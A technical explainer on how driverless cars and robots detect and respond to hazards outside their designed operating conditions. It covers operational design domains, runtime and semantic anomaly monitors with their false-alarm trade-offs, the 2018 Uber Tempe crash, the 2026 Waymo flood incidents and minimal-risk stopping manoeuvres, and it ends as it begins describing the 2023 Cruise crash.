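# How autonomous vehicles and robots should act in emergencies their designers did not specify

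## What does it mean for a machine to be outside its specified scenarios?

Engineers design and test driverless cars, robots and drones for a stated range of conditions, and some of these machines eventually meet conditions outside it. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected water that the car might be unable to cross, and the car slowed down but drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The flood swept the car into a creek, ConsumerAffairs reported in *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*.

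An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human driver, for as long as it is active. Its designers write down the roads, weather, speeds, times and areas in which it should work, and this range is its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), notes that "designed" here means "specified". An ODD is therefore a written description, and it can include the state of the machine, such as how far its sensors reach, as well as the state of the road.

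A system's fallback is what happens when it can no longer continue the trip as planned. In some partly automated cars, a person takes the wheel. A robotaxi has to perform the fallback itself, and it usually aims for a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The UN regulation of 2026 calls it a "mitigated risk condition".

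Two legal terms, both developed for human conduct, are relevant alongside the engineering ones. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, and drivers owe it to the people around them. The standard of care is the level of care that someone under that duty must meet.

### Five situations that look alike

People use "outside its specified scenarios" for at least five different predicaments, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

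A vehicle can end up outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in, even when its designers foresaw the hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The designers excluded heavy rain, but the car is caught in it anyway. Because the condition is on a list, the machine or its operator can check for it, though checking may not be enough. Before a storm flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had tracked it and cut the size of its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The company paused the service at about 11 a.m., but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another sat disabled across town.

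An unspecified hazard inside the ODD is harder to catch because there is no list to check it against. The street may be dry, mapped and well lit, but have something in the road that nobody wrote a requirement or ran a test for. Koopman and Widen suggest the example of a construction worker in yellow clothing whom the software fails to recognise as a person, because too few people in its training data wore yellow. Many failures inside the ODD are more mundane. Waymo's designers had plainly thought of school buses, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing.

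The San Antonio flood falls between these cases. The software had a category for dangerous water but no adequate response to it on faster roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and, as an interim remedy, narrowed their approved scope of operation to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on those roads. The same rain on the same road could therefore be inside the ODD one day and outside it the next because the company had changed the specification.

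A fault in the machine is a failure of the vehicle in ordinary surroundings, such as when a stone cracks a lidar (a laser range sensor) or a computer fails. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers such faults, so ISO 21448 excludes them. In the other four situations, every component may be working as its makers intended, in which case a self-test would find nothing wrong.

Ordinary events can also combine in a way that nobody tested. Waymo cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software gave the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Construction zones and hazards to steer around are both routine, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. For illustration, 30 everyday conditions form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four, before anyone varies a speed or a distance.

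A crash changes which actions are safe. In 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback. The exact sequence was probably hard to foresee, and Cruise tried to present the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. Koopman and Widen reply persuasively that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has established where that person is, however the collision came about.

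### Known, unknown and hazardous

ISO 21448 concerns harm from a system that has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense, but whose sensors cannot perceive enough or whose specification is incomplete. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The 2019 version called these scenarios "safe" or "unsafe", as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes, and people still use those labels in conversation.

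| | Safe (not hazardous) | Unsafe (hazardous) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system copes, and tests confirm it | Developers redesign the function, restrict it, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope with a surprise | The system would behave dangerously, and nobody has found out yet |

Most of the work is moving scenarios out of the bottom right-hand cell. Developers analyse the design, vary conditions in simulation and drive on real roads to look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that set off a dangerous reaction. Once they find one, the scenario is known and they can do something about it, as Waymo did when it restricted its operating scope. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) caution in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not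 their risk, so one common scenario can matter more than a thousand very rare ones.

Testing can shrink the set of unknown unsafe scenarios, but it cannot show that none remain. Testers cannot inspect this set directly, because a scenario is no longer unknown once they have written it down. A long run of clean tests is evidence that dangerous surprises are rare, but streets keep changing, which can create new ones. The standard accounts for this by calling for developers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable "with sufficient confidence", and to keep monitoring vehicles after release.

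That kind of confidence requires a great deal of driving. In the standard's worked example, hazardous events follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving d miles without an event is e^(−λd). This chance falls to 0.05 after about 3/λ miles, so a developer must drive that far without an event to be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ. For a rate of one event per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 300 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The calculation also assumes that the software and the traffic stay the same throughout.

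In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note that the driving distance required to validate safety becomes infeasible for highly automated systems, so they reviewed ways to reduce it. Every method had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### How often a fleet meets something new

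There is a way to estimate the unknown from the known. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives it in a simple form. Suppose a record holds N events, and n of them are of a kind that appears only once. The chance that the next event is of a kind not yet in the record is then roughly

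P(new kind) ≈ n / N.

If we remove one event at random from the record, the rest of the record contains no other event of its kind in exactly n of the N possible cases. The proportion of one-off events therefore shows how often something new has been turning up.

Every number in this example is invented except the fleet's mileage. A fleet logs one unusual event per 1,000 miles, so after 200 million miles it has logged 200,000. Engineers sort these events into kinds and find 400 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is 400/200,000, or 0.2%. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, the imaginary fleet logs 4,000 unusual events a week, and about eight of them are of a kind it has never recorded. A single car driving 12,000 miles a year would meet one such event in about 42 years. If one new kind in a hundred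 is dangerous, the fleet meets a dangerous new kind of event roughly every three months.

More driving makes new kinds of event less frequent, but how much less depends on how many rare kinds there are. If the fleet drives another 200 million miles, which takes about a year, N reaches 400,000. If most kinds of event are fairly common, the one-offs might drop to 40, and a new kind would then appear about once in two and a half weeks. If instead there are a great many kinds, each very rare (a heavy tail), the one-offs might rise to 700, and the fleet would still meet seven new kinds a week, down from eight. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release may be unaffordable.

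This estimate is questionable for several reasons. It assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) makes explicit, but one storm floods many streets at once, and a launch in a new city changes the distribution. The estimate also depends on what counts as a "kind", since every event is unique if described in enough detail. Events that the logging software misses never enter the record. One earlier sighting may also not be enough to learn from, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a system has met, but fewer times than some chosen minimum. The exact figure of eight a week therefore means little, but an event too unlikely to matter to one driver can still happen every week in a large fleet.

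### Safety with nobody there to improvise

Human drivers also meet situations that are new to them, and they usually cope. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that the usual definitions of safety implicitly rely on this. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. A manufacturer lists the hazards, reduces the risk from each, and treats the vehicle as safe within its stated environment.

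On their account, that procedure worked because a driver handled whatever the list left out. The driver coped with objects that no engineer had listed, noticed when conditions exceeded what the car could handle, made room for other people's emergencies, and observed legal and ethical limits that are hard to write down as hazards. Without a driver, the machine has to do all of this, or it doesn't get done.

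A robotaxi that cannot interpret a scene may stop in its lane and block a fire engine. It has still done well by the narrow definition, because it has hit nothing. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively resulted in harm to a person, but delaying a fire crew still creates risk.

Koopman and Widen would therefore redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout the vehicle's life. Acceptable risk is normally one of them. Another might require a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is near, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates. They widen "loss" to include harm to outsiders, such as a fire crew the vehicle delays. They also drop the phrase that limits a safety argument to a given operating environment, because the vehicle must still respond acceptably when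 events push it outside that environment.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to ISO 21448. The standard lists leaving the ODD as a reason for fallback, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that its hazard analysis explicitly extends beyond the ODD. A more serious problem is that people have to write the constraints, and a list of constraints can have gaps just as a list of hazards can. But a constraint covers more situations than a test scenario, which mostly covers itself and close variants. "Do not move until you know where the injured person is" applies even to crashes that nobody imagined.

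Waymo reports that, over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, which is nearly all driving, but it is little evidence of how the cars act in a rare emergency such as a citywide flood.

### Who can act

In such an emergency, the machine is always present and reacts fastest, but it can rely only on a design that has just proved incomplete. Remote staff can provide remote assistance, giving the machine advice or confirmation while it keeps driving. They can also pull a whole fleet off the road, as Waymo did in November 2026. But they need a working connection. One mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco followed a concert that overloaded the mobile network, and an earthquake could disrupt the network more severely. Koopman and Widen regard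 remote teams as an interim measure because a large fleet is practical only if its cars seldom need them.

That leaves the passengers, bystanders, police officers and firefighters on the scene. They may be the only ones who can see that somebody is lying under the car. Few of them know how to move a driverless vehicle, and a fire crew that stops to deal with one takes time from the emergency it came for.

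## How can a machine tell that it was not built for what it faces?

An ADS can respond to an unforeseen danger only if something detects that there is one. A runtime monitor does this by checking, during operation, whether the machine's inputs, outputs and surroundings are still within what the machine can handle. It can compare them with the written limits of the ODD, the data that trained the system, or general knowledge of how the world works. Each of these comparisons misses dangers that another would catch.

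### Checking the written limits

The simplest monitors check whether the system is still within its ODD. Engineers choose conditions that a sensor or data feed can measure, such as rainfall, speed and location, and set a permitted range for each. The monitor raises an alarm when a value leaves its range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a landing aircraft whose neural network finds the runway in camera images. It checks the aircraft's distance to the runway, two angles that fix its position and three that describe how it is tilted and turned. For example, the distance must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll at most 10 degrees either way. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify them in advance.

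Waymo's interim remedy after the San Antonio flood applies the same idea to a whole fleet. It consists of weather-related operational controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to the recall filing with NHTSA. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of a forecast storm, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

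A limit has to be set on something measurable, but what matters often can't be measured. No data feed gives the depth of water on every street, so the controls use weather as a stand-in. In Atlanta in May 2026, streets flooded before the official flash-flood advisory went out, according to Waymo's statement in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The company did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which can happen on a dry day when every weather reading is in range.

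### Comparing the scene with the training data

A novelty detector learns what the training data looked like and flags inputs that look different, so it needs no list of conditions. Dario and colleagues built a deliberately simple one using four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the number of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. They fitted a statistical curve to each property and marked off the extreme ends, for example the outermost 1%. A new image triggers an alarm if any of its four values falls in those extremes. More elaborate detectors use a neural network to turn the image into a long list of numbers, then measure how far that list is from the lists for familiar images.

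However, a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong, so Dario and colleagues added a monitor of the network's internal values. It stores the range of values that accompanied correct detections and flags anything outside that range.

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on 2,212 simulated images of runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20% of the images. Together, the monitors caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected many images that the network had got right. These made up 31% of all the images, so roughly three in four alarms were false. When heavy noise was added to the images, the novelty detector rejected every image and therefore caught every error. The researchers conclude that monitors that reject so much usable data are not ready for safety-critical systems.

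Results for road vehicles are similar. *TRIM* (2026) tests monitors for software that locates objects in three dimensions. The strongest monitor has a false alarm rate of 24% when its threshold is set to catch half of the failures, and 64% when it is set to catch 90%. At 99%, every version tested has a false alarm rate of at least 92%, which makes the alarm nearly meaningless. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) instead sets a limit on false alarms first. Its detector finds 23% of anomalies with a limit of 1%, and 53% with a limit of 5%.

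### When the parts are familiar but the scene is odd

Some Tesla cars have reacted to inactive traffic lights that a lorry was carrying, and others have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, argue that no single component was at fault, since the software had detected real traffic lights and real images of stop signs. They use the term "semantic anomaly" for a scene that combines familiar things in a way that changes their meaning. A novelty detector may miss such a scene because its training data may contain plenty of traffic lights and lorries.

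Their monitor uses a large language model to answer the question. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a short text listing the objects and their locations. The monitor then prompts the language model to reason through the list and judge whether anything on it could confuse the car. The researchers built 69 cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. Some had ordinary stop signs and traffic lights, and others had stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on lorries, or oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. The odd scenes made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions.

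The language-model monitor caught 92% of the anomalies, compared with 30% and 48% for two statistical detectors. It also raised a false alarm in 22% of ordinary observations, or about one every two seconds at two observations a second. Many of these errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With perfect descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. But it caught only 9% of the object detector's own mistakes, while one of the statistical detectors caught 80% at a similar false alarm rate, so a car would need both types of monitor.

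Language models that reason in words are also slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to answer. A car at 40 mph covers more than 300 metres in that time. They therefore split the work between two models. A fast model converts a description of the scene into numbers and compares them with stored examples of normal experience. If none is similar enough, a slower language model assesses whether the difference matters, while the machine acts only in ways that keep its safe options available.

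In the CARLA driving simulator, the best fast detector caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, although the researchers gave it error-free object descriptions. In a trial with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the landing go ahead. Another version of the detector compared camera images directly. Its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when the researchers removed from its store every route where anomalies later appeared, because it flagged unfamiliar streets even when nothing was wrong.

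Since then the field has moved to real photographs and to vision-language models, which take the image itself as input. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, compared 33 of these models. When they simply asked whether a traffic scene was anomalous, the most accurate model was right 85% of the time and took 25 seconds. They then trained a much smaller open model for the task. It caught 91% of anomalies, was right 94% of the time overall and took 0.08 seconds per image.

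In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the time for a larger job from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Speed is no longer the main obstacle for this kind of monitor. But one common way of compressing the model for speed worked tolerably only on still images. On video, the compressed model caught just 10.6% of anomalies.

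### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the images in Brusnicki and colleagues' test were anomalous. On the road hardly any are, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 contains a novel hazard. A monitor catches 99% of these hazards and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of ordinary scenes. Ten million scenes contain 100 novel hazards, of which the monitor catches 99. The same ten million scenes produce about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore right about 1 time in 100. In general,

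P(hazard | alarm) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of scenes with a novel hazard, r is the share of those hazards that the monitor catches, and f is the false alarm rate in ordinary scenes. When p is tiny, f matters far more than r. Catching 100% of hazards instead of 99% would hardly change the result, while making false alarms a hundred times rarer would make about half of the alarms real.

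This imaginary monitor is also much better than real ones. Brusnicki and colleagues' figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3% for their model. If 1 scene in 100,000 were anomalous, only about one in 3,500 of its alarms would be real.

Suppose every alarm stopped the car. If each tenth of a mile counts as one scene, Waymo's 4 million miles a week make 40 million scenes, 400 of them with a novel hazard. The imaginary monitor would catch 396 of the hazards but stop cars needlessly 40,000 times, or nearly 6,000 times a day. If each stop blocked a lane for two minutes, lanes would be blocked for a total of more than 1,300 hours a week. Every sudden stop would also risk a rear-end collision. No city would tolerate this for long, so the company would have to make the monitor less sensitive or give its alarms less control over the car.

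Requiring two alarms in a row would probably help less than expected, because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If false alarms were independent, their rate would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, and about 90% of alarms would be real. A more promising approach is to use what is already known about p. In a severe storm, perhaps 1 scene in 100 contains dangerous water, and then about 10 in 11 of the same monitor's alarms are real. A rain gauge cannot find the flooded street, but engineers can use its readings to decide when to give the camera's alarms more weight. An alarm can also trigger a less disruptive response than a stop, such as the slower second check that Sinha and colleagues use.

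### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, and the way they dealt with them contributed to a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data. The road was dry and lit, and the car was within Uber's 45 mph limit for its tests, so a check of the written limits would have found nothing wrong.

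| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
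| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had the woman in view for more than five seconds, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never tracked her path across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

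Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the second began. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision entirely, and by then it was too late. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

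The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But the software also had enough time to stop the car. Its limits allowed a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³. Stopping from 45 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then the label had been changing for about three seconds. A monitor could have treated the changing labels as a warning even if it could not tell a pedestrian from a bicycle. Dario and colleagues note that some monitors do check for this kind of inconsistency, such as labels that flip or objects that disappear between frames. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes and to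 brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable.

### The floods of 2026

In San Antonio, the car recognised the water but only slowed down. The NHTSA filing gives no cause for this. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the incident, and the company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed its report in May.

Later that month, with Waymo's interim restrictions in place, a storm hit Atlanta. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the AJC, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a stop, and got itself out after 5 to 10 minutes. Under a bridge, it then took the lane with more water, although other cars were getting through in the next lane. The 20-minute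 commute took two and a half hours. Waymo suspended service in six US cities after the storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

The San Francisco storm of 18 November brought 2.31 inches of rain to the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Even with a reduced fleet, Waymo had at least five cars immobile on flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). One passenger was stuck at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved the car remotely. It is unclear how many cars had stopped because they detected water and how many the water had disabled.

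These cars failed in different ways. Unlike the one in San Antonio, the car in Atlanta entered the water at normal speed, which suggests that it either missed the flood or misjudged its depth. Depth is easy to misjudge because a deep pool can have the same surface as a shallow puddle. In the recall over freeway construction zones, NHTSA also lists two kinds of failure, wrong priorities and not recognising the zone at all. A car that misses the water needs better detection, but the San Antonio car had detected it and needed a better response.

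### Does a monitor need to know what the hazard is?

A machine may be able to tell by monitoring the errors in its own predictions, without identifying the hazard. A monitor that must recognize specific hazards may fail on one its designers did not specify, which is when it is most needed. An automated driving system constantly forecasts where other road users will be, and a moment later it can measure how wrong it was. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats these errors as a stream whose statistical pattern changes when the car enters an unfamiliar situation. The monitor must raise an alarm soon after that change, with few false alarms before it.

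A stricter limit on false alarms means a longer delay, as *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out, but the price can be modest. A standard method keeps a running score that rises when the errors look more like the unfamiliar pattern than the normal one, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. If the errors are independent, the delay is roughly

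delay ≈ ln(T) / D,

where T is the average number of predictions between false alarms and D measures how different the two patterns are. Take ten predictions a second and D = 1. Allowing one false alarm an hour gives T = 36,000 and a delay of about 1.05 seconds. Allowing one every thousand hours raises the delay to about 1.75 seconds. False alarms become a thousand times rarer, and a car at 40 mph travels about 12 metres further before the alarm. With a subtler change, say D = 0.1, both delays are ten times as long, which is too slow for most emergencies on a road.

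The floods are the best argument for giving a monitor some understanding of what it sees. Standing water does not contradict any forecast about other road users, and the car's plan looks fine until the wheels lose their grip. A car can also drive over a fire hose without a jolt and cut off a fire crew's water. Sinha and colleagues describe an air taxi whose vision system has located its landing pad with high confidence, on a building that is on fire. In each case the danger comes from what the thing is or does, and the geometry of the scene does not reveal it. Understanding meaning also helps a monitor dismiss false alarms, because only a system that can tell a billboard from a road sign can safely ignore a stop sign printed on a billboard.

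So a monitor doesn't need to identify an object to recognize that it might collide with the machine. In Tempe, it would have been enough to detect that something was moving into the car's lane. For other kinds of harm, the monitor needs some understanding of consequences, such as whether a surface will support a car, but it still doesn't need the exact name of the hazard. The San Antonio incident shows that a correct label doesn't help if the car then does the wrong thing.

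One approach is to monitor the car's action together with the scene. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a vision-language model that is given the start of a video clip, predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and then compares that prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised a false alarm on 12% of the right ones. The comparison was almost always correct, so most errors came from predicting the wrong action. In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip in that variant, during which a car at 40 mph would travel about half a mile.

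## Is stopping always the safest response?

An automated driving system (ADS) is designed by default to stop the car when it cannot continue the trip. It performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that takes the car to a minimal risk condition. *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) describes the manoeuvre as the system's last countermeasure. Once it starts, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. A car that pauses because the weather has changed, but is still within its operational design domain (ODD), is therefore not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

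The manoeuvre is also separate from emergency braking for an obstacle, which runs in parallel. The manoeuvre is meant to stop the vehicle in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest.

### The kinds of stop

ISO's three examples of what can trigger the manoeuvre are a failure in part of the ADS or the vehicle, an imminent exit from the ODD, and a person not taking the wheel when they were supposed to. The standard does not cover how to detect a failure or decide to start the manoeuvre, because there are many possible causes and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. None of the three examples obviously fits a hazard inside the ODD that the designers did not specify.

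The standard divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets requirements and tests for the two simplest types, both lane stops. A straight stop is essentially controlled braking, so on a bend it could carry the car out of its lane. An in-lane stop adds enough steering to keep the car in its lane. A shoulder stop is much more demanding because the car has to find a free stretch of shoulder and a gap in every lane it crosses.

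Whether a car should stop where it is depends on what still works and on the traffic. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper by the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends that a car leave the driving lane and park if it can still steer, brake, accelerate and sense its surroundings well enough. Otherwise it should make a controlled stop in its path. The paper's reasons for stopping in the path include a broken axle, redundant sensors that give conflicting readings, sudden white-out snow and a flooded road. If a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once, the automated driving system may be unable to perform any fallback maneuver, and a simpler vehicle function has to stop the car.

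A car may also have to switch from one type of stop to another partway through, and the ISO framework provides for this. In the consortium's example, a car loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and heads for the side of the road on its reserve battery. If it can't get across the traffic before the battery runs out, it has to stop in its lane. The consortium wanted designs to keep that simpler stop available throughout the manoeuvre. It also asked standards bodies to work out when a car should give up trying to park, since the definition of a minimal risk condition contains no such criterion.

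### A minimal risk can still be too high

A car stopped in a motorway lane in fog can be in a minimal risk condition, because it is stable and may be in less danger than if it had kept driving blind. The remaining danger may still be unacceptable.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish a safe state from a minimal risk condition. A safe state poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition is the state the safety mechanism brings the car to, and its risk may be higher than people accept. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

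The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a system should be able to reach from the one it ends up in. Stopping on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on clearly qualifies as a minimal risk condition, but it is harder to say whether stopping in an active lane does. A system that cannot reach the condition expected of it has failed, but it should still reduce the risk as far as it can. This seems right, and it prevents a manufacturer from counting every stop as a success.

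*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because systems degrade in such different ways. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault might continue to a hard shoulder, whereas a shuttle with a damaged lidar might have to halt at once. BSI's guide to what it calls minimal risk events treats the trigger, the manoeuvre and the stopped condition as a single package. Reaching a better stopping place can require a more dangerous drive. The first version of the guide recommends the combination of manoeuvre and stopped condition with the lowest overall risk.

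For a whole fleet, the risk from stops depends on how often they happen, how risky the place is, and how soon somebody moves the vehicle. Roughly,

expected crashes = n × (m + rT),

where n is the number of stops, m is the risk of the manoeuvre itself, r is the risk per minute of standing in that place, and T is the number of minutes before the vehicle moves.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet makes 1,000 stops a week on quiet streets, where a stationary car has a one-in-a-million chance per minute of being in a serious crash. It also makes 10 stops a week in motorway lanes, where the chance is one in a thousand per minute. Every stop lasts ten minutes, and m is small enough to ignore. The stops on quiet streets then lead to about one serious crash every two years, and the motorway stops lead to one every ten weeks. Halving the wait on the motorway would prevent five times as many crashes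 as eliminating the quiet-street stops. So a designer can tolerate frequent stops in a low-risk place, but should accept stops in a motorway lane only for rare failures, and only where help comes quickly.

### Ten minutes in the lane or one kilometre to the exit

Suppose a car on a motorway with no shoulder develops a fault one kilometre before an exit. It can stop in its lane and wait ten minutes for help, or it can drive to the exit at 30 km/h (19 mph), which takes two minutes. The rates in this comparison are also invented.

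If the car stops, the chance of a serious crash is again one in a thousand per minute, or about 1% over ten minutes. If it drives on, other traffic may still run into it. A slow car is easier to avoid than a stationary one, so suppose that this risk is half as high per minute, which comes to 0.1% over two minutes. The car may also cause a crash itself because of its fault. Call the chance of that q. Continuing is safer if

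0.1% + q < 1%,

which means that q must be below 0.9%, or about 1 in 110.

| Condition of the car | q, the chance that the fault causes a crash on the way | Total risk of driving to the exit | Risk of stopping for ten minutes | Wait at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fault, such as one failed rear sensor | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% | 1.1 minutes |
| Weakened forward vision | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 2 minutes |
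| Poor forward vision | 0.9% | 1% | 1% | 10 minutes |
| Almost no forward vision | 5% | 5.1% | 1% | 51 minutes |

Driving on is about nine times safer for the car with the minor fault, but stopping is about five times safer for the car with almost no forward vision. The result depends mainly on q. Halving both traffic risks would lower the break-even value of q only from 0.9% to 0.45%, whereas q itself varies 500-fold between the top and bottom rows.

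Engineers can estimate q for a fault they have studied, for example by disabling a sensor in tests and counting the errors. When a hazard is unspecified, the car can't identify what is wrong, so there is little basis for assuming that q is small. This is the best argument for stopping when the cause is unknown. The argument is weaker on a fast road than on a city street, because stopping on a fast road is also very risky.

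The comparison leaves out two things that could change the answer. The chance of a crash is probably highest just after the car stops, when the drivers behind have had no warning, so assuming a constant rate per minute overstates the benefit of a quick rescue. Passengers may also get out into moving traffic. An empty car avoids that danger, but people in other vehicles are still at risk.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

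In the Cruise crash, the car stopped, then did its worst harm when it moved again to find a better place to stop. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to conduct a technical review, which reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

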